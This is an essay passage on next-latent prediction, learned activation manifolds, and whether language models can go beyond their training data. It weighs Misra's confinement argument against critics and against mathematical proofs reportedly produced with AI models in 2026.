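Next-latent prediction adds a small network during training. It takes the final activation for one token, together with the token that comes next, and predicts the final activation for that next token. The model then minimises

L = L_token + λ₁L_state + λ₂L_output

where L_token is the usual next-token loss, L_state is the gap between the predicted and actual activations, and L_output is the gap between the token probabilities that the two activations give. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. Training treats the actual activation as a fixed target, since the model could otherwise shrink the gap by making all its activations alike. The finished model can generate text without the small network.

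In the example with dashes, the activation at the tenth dash has to contain the letter, because the letter comes next. The small network must predict that activation from the one at the ninth dash plus the extra dash, which carries no information about the letter. The ninth activation therefore has to contain the letter too, and the same argument works back to the first dash. Teoh and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, every final activation is a belief state, though real training only approximates this.

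On the Manhattan random walks, the method raised compression from 0.65 under ordinary training to 0.71, and the share of valid routes under frequent random detours from 85 to 95 per cent. The effective number of dimensions in the final activations fell from 160 to 53. However, a model trained to predict several future tokens at once did equally well on detours and used 58 dimensions, although its compression score was only 0.64. Much of the benefit may come from predicting further ahead, whether the model predicts tokens or states.

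Beckmann and colleagues examined the internal maps of two of these models, which have the same size and the same amount of training.

| Measure (%) | Next-token training | With next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified reliably | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Streets recovered by a probe | 81.9 | 94.8 |
| Moves at which the model mistakes its location | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Test rides without an illegal move | 96.7 | 97.3 |
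| Adversarial detours completed | 77.5 | 78.5 |

The representation of streets improved most, as expected, since the next state depends on where a street leads. Behaviour on these harder tests hardly changed. Next-latent prediction also packed the intersections more tightly, averaging 42 degrees from their nearest neighbour instead of 47, yet the model got its location wrong less than half as often. Something other than overlap must therefore also affect the error rate.

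The gains on ordinary language are smaller still. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The best version with next-latent prediction averaged 59.2 per cent on eight benchmarks, compared with 58.8 for ordinary training, and was slightly worse at predicting the next token. On short stories, however, its activations contained more information about words up to 20 tokens ahead. The researchers didn't study how those activations are arranged, so it isn't known whether the added pressure towards belief states also produces the curves that the manifold account describes.

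## Does moving on a learned manifold confine a model to what it was trained on?

A better training objective can improve a model's internal map of its data. Misra argues that even a perfect map of this kind would not let a transformer make discoveries like Einstein's. His argument of October 2025 has three premises:

1. A model reasons well only while its states stay on a manifold. When they leave it, the model confidently makes things up.
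2. The training data fix that manifold.
3. A discovery such as relativity needs a conceptual structure that lies outside it.

In the podcast episode that *Columbia CS Professor* summarises, Misra concluded that "these models navigate, they do not create", and that creation would take an advance in architecture. By the same reasoning, he argued that a model can improve itself up to a point, but beyond that it can only generate the kind of thing it learned in training.

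### Relativity without Einstein

Misra (2025), in *Language models*, illustrates the argument by imagining a model that has unlimited compute but has learned only the physics from before 1915. He grants that it could refine Newton's approximations and connect existing results creatively, but says it would never reject absolute time and propose spacetime.

The cutoff date doesn't fit the example. Einstein rejected absolute time in 1905, and Hermann Minkowski proposed spacetime in 1908, so the training data would include both ideas. It would lack only general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of spacetime. A test of the step Misra describes would need training data that ends before 1905.

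Even then, the data would contain much of the mathematics. *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops* (Misra, 2026) retells the history. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald defended the aether theory by proposing that moving objects contract by just enough to hide the effect. By 1904, Lorentz had essentially the equations that Einstein derived a year later from two simple principles. Einstein's contribution was largely a new interpretation of the equations, and it isn't obvious how to tell whether an interpretation lies on or off a surface in activation space.

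Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, makes a related argument about general relativity without relying on manifolds. Einstein described discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction. Zahavy accepts that AI has mastered finding statistical patterns and is quickly mastering deduction, but argues that it has no mechanism for the jump. Einstein had very little data showing that a new theory of gravity was needed, so compressing the available observations would not have produced one.

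The researcher Michael Hla has tried a version of the thought experiment. He trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens from old books and newspapers, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* His cutoff of 1900 avoids the problem with Misra's date. But Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many, so a failure by Hla's model would reveal little about a model with unlimited compute. A success would be more informative, if no later physics had got into the data or the prompts.

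### Between the known points

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, holds a similar view of deep learning in general. In the 2021 edition of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he explains that natural data lie on low-dimensional manifolds and that networks generalise by interpolating along them. For example, moving along the manifold of handwritten digits turns one digit into another through legible shapes, whereas averaging their pixels gives a blur. Chollet thinks this interpolation works only for inputs close to the training data. He attributes people's ability to cope with situations unlike any they have met to abstraction and reasoning, so he favours combining deep learning with a search over programs.

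Both views depend on what interpolation means. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use the standard definition, under which a model interpolates when a new point lies in the convex hull of the training points, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. They argue that in more than 100 dimensions, new points almost never lie in that region.

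A simple calculation shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 training points, each with 4,096 independent coordinates. A new point's first coordinate has a 2 in 1,001 chance of being higher or lower than all 1,000 training values. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 4,096 coordinates is 99.97 per cent, and any such point is outside the hull. Adding data helps little, because the number of training points needed to make a new point likely to fall inside the hull grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. By this definition, networks extrapolate whenever they handle a new image or sentence, and the claim that they only interpolate is false.

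*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replies that high-dimensional data often lie on a manifold of much lower dimension, where interpolation can still take place. On the weekday circle, for example, the point halfway along the arc from Monday to Tuesday lies between two known points, even though it is outside the heptagon that forms the convex hull of the seven days.

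This answers the objection to Chollet's claim but makes the claim harder to test. When a concept has one or two dimensions, a researcher can see which points lie between the known ones. Mabrok estimates that in small models, the activations as a whole lie on a manifold with 1 to 3 per cent as many dimensions as the space around it. If the same ratio held for a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the manifold would have 41 to 123 dimensions, and many new points could again fall outside the region that the training data surround.

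### New paths over old ground

Misra's first two premises also depend on what belongs to the manifold. If it consists of every state the trained network can produce, the network can never leave it, but this doesn't limit discovery, because any state that occurs during a discovery is also on the manifold. If it consists only of states that resemble those for the training texts, the premises are a substantive claim about what happens when a model does something new. To test that claim, researchers would have to map those states in a frontier model and follow the model's activations during original work.

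Nobody has measured the manifold of a frontier model as a whole. The curves found in Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku each cover one narrow family of inputs. The wind-tunnel experiments show that small transformers can update beliefs accurately on tasks like those they trained on, but they don't show where a large model's abilities end.

Even if every state were familiar, the states could still come in a new order. Anyone who knows the single-digit multiplication tables and how to carry can use those routine steps to multiply two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before. A model that writes out its reasoning works in a similar way, since each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next prediction. The weights fix how the model responds to a text, but not which texts it receives. In the podcast episode *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI*, Misra points out that the possible prompts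 of 8,000 tokens outnumber the electrons in all the galaxies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of such prompts has 37,592 digits.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, proved that transformers can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time if their number of intermediate steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input. Under standard assumptions, transformers without such steps can solve far fewer problems. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training finds them. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did well on the ARC puzzles, which Chollet had designed to resist memorisation. He suggested that the model was searching through possible chains of thought, which he regards as more than interpolation.

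Errors accumulate over a long chain, as they did on the taxi model's longest rides, but a program that checks each step can reject chains that contain one. Such a program also supplies information from outside the model, which Misra's argument about self-improvement allows.

Misra's own early work suggests how much a prompt can add to what a model learned in training. In 2020 he invented a query language for cricket statistics and wrote roughly 1,500 English questions with translations into the language. For each new question, his system put the most similar examples into GPT-3's prompt. GPT-3 gave the language's tokens very low probabilities at first, but these rose with each example to almost 100 per cent. Misra describes this as Bayesian updating. GPT-3 had presumably learned enough about other formal languages to pick up a new one, but this means the manifold must have been one that could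 include a language that didn't exist when training ended.

### Learning the output or the program

In the *Shannon* essay, Misra restates the limit using two measures of complexity. The digits of pi look random, so their Shannon entropy, a measure of unpredictability, is as high as possible. But their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces them, is tiny. Misra says deep learning reduces Shannon entropy and so learns "the outputs" but not "the program".

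However, training does not favour outputs over programs in this way. A model that assigns equal probability to every digit of pi has a loss of log₂10, or about 3.32 bits, per digit. A model that contains the program and can run it has a loss of zero. Running the program therefore gives the lowest possible loss, but gradient descent may not find the program.

Misra's claim that moving on a learned manifold confines a model to what it was trained on is accurate for some networks but fails as a general rule. The orbit model predicted planetary motion extremely well without acquiring Newton's law in a form it could reuse. But the transformers trained on Mess3 saw only letters and still came to represent beliefs about the hidden states that generated those letters, and Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers with an algorithm that researchers have partly traced.

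### The mathematics of 2026

Results in mathematics and computer science now provide a more direct test. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), refuted two hypotheses about how hard basic problems are. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The obvious methods take time proportional to about n², and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The new algorithm lowers it to 1.9992. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

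The practical gain is negligible, since the 3SUM algorithm would save less than 2 per cent of the time on a list of a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors. But computer scientists had assumed both hypotheses to show that many other problems are hard, so the hypotheses would have appeared in a model's training data mostly as working assumptions. An internal Anthropic model nevertheless produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. A model can therefore reach a conclusion that contradicts the prevailing view in its training data.

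In the same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result implies that the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle, is true in every dimension. Human mathematicians had not settled the three-dimensional case until 2025.

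On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he worked on it with Claude for about six weeks and that the proof fills 175,187 files of Lean code. Independent groups confirmed it the next day. Alpöge says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics.

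These results refute the broad version of the confinement argument, that a language model can only reproduce or lightly rearrange what people already know. They are also strong evidence against the view in *Columbia CS Professor* that progress was levelling off. But the narrower version says only that models can't create a new conceptual framework, and a new proof doesn't necessarily contain one. Misra had allowed from the start that models could connect existing results creatively, and a theorem already follows from its axioms.

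### A new proof or a new theory

Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* explains the distinction with negative numbers. Nobody, however skilled at arithmetic, can subtract three from two until someone has invented negative numbers. Mathematicians call this kind of invention theory building.

In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If Claude's proof contains a new type of mathematics, Misra's narrower claim is also false, but a proof with only a new connection would not refute it, because Misra allows for connections. Tao could also have been wrong, and existing methods may have been enough.

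Nobody can yet say which is true. The proof is 17 million lines long, and Alpöge himself does not understand all of it. OpenAI's model had earlier proved a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof used many ideas people had already toyed with. At first glance, he thought the ingredients of Claude's proof were completely different. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell whether Claude's proof was a conceptual breakthrough or an enormous use of known techniques. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work. Tao's comment is about what people have understood so far, so it leaves open what the proof contains. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also drafted a 900-page proof without AI.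 If it holds up, comparing the two may show which new concepts, if any, the problem required.

Models might be slower at theory building for a practical reason unrelated to manifolds. A computer can check a proof within a day, so developers can reward a model for correct proofs. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel raises the possibility that the value of a new concept could take a century to become clear. Developers can't wait that long for a training signal, which would make theory building hard to train but not impossible for a transformer.

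Misra has changed his emphasis since October 2025. In March 2026, he said in *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* that if a model trained on physics from before 1916 or 1911 did discover relativity, "then we have AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He had earlier presented this as impossible for a language model, but now he treated it as a test that some future system might pass. He said AGI would require learning that continues after training and a move from correlation to causation, and he still maintained that scale alone would not be enough.

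Columbia University's *Talks & Media* lists Misra's later essays, including one from February 2026 whose title gives a different limit: *AI Can Prove Theorems. It Can't Pick Which Ones Matter*. The Riemann proof is compatible with that, since people chose the problem long ago and Alpöge chose the approach. The latest essay listed dates from September, before the results on 3SUM, local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis.

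Invented physics may offer a fairer test than history, because no model can have read about it. Zhang (2026) proposes a four-stage test in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. The model has to infer the rules of an unfamiliar physics, formulate them, make predictions and review its work. Scoring the stages separately would show where the reasoning fails. But the experimenter tells the model it is in a new world, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself that the old physics needed replacing.
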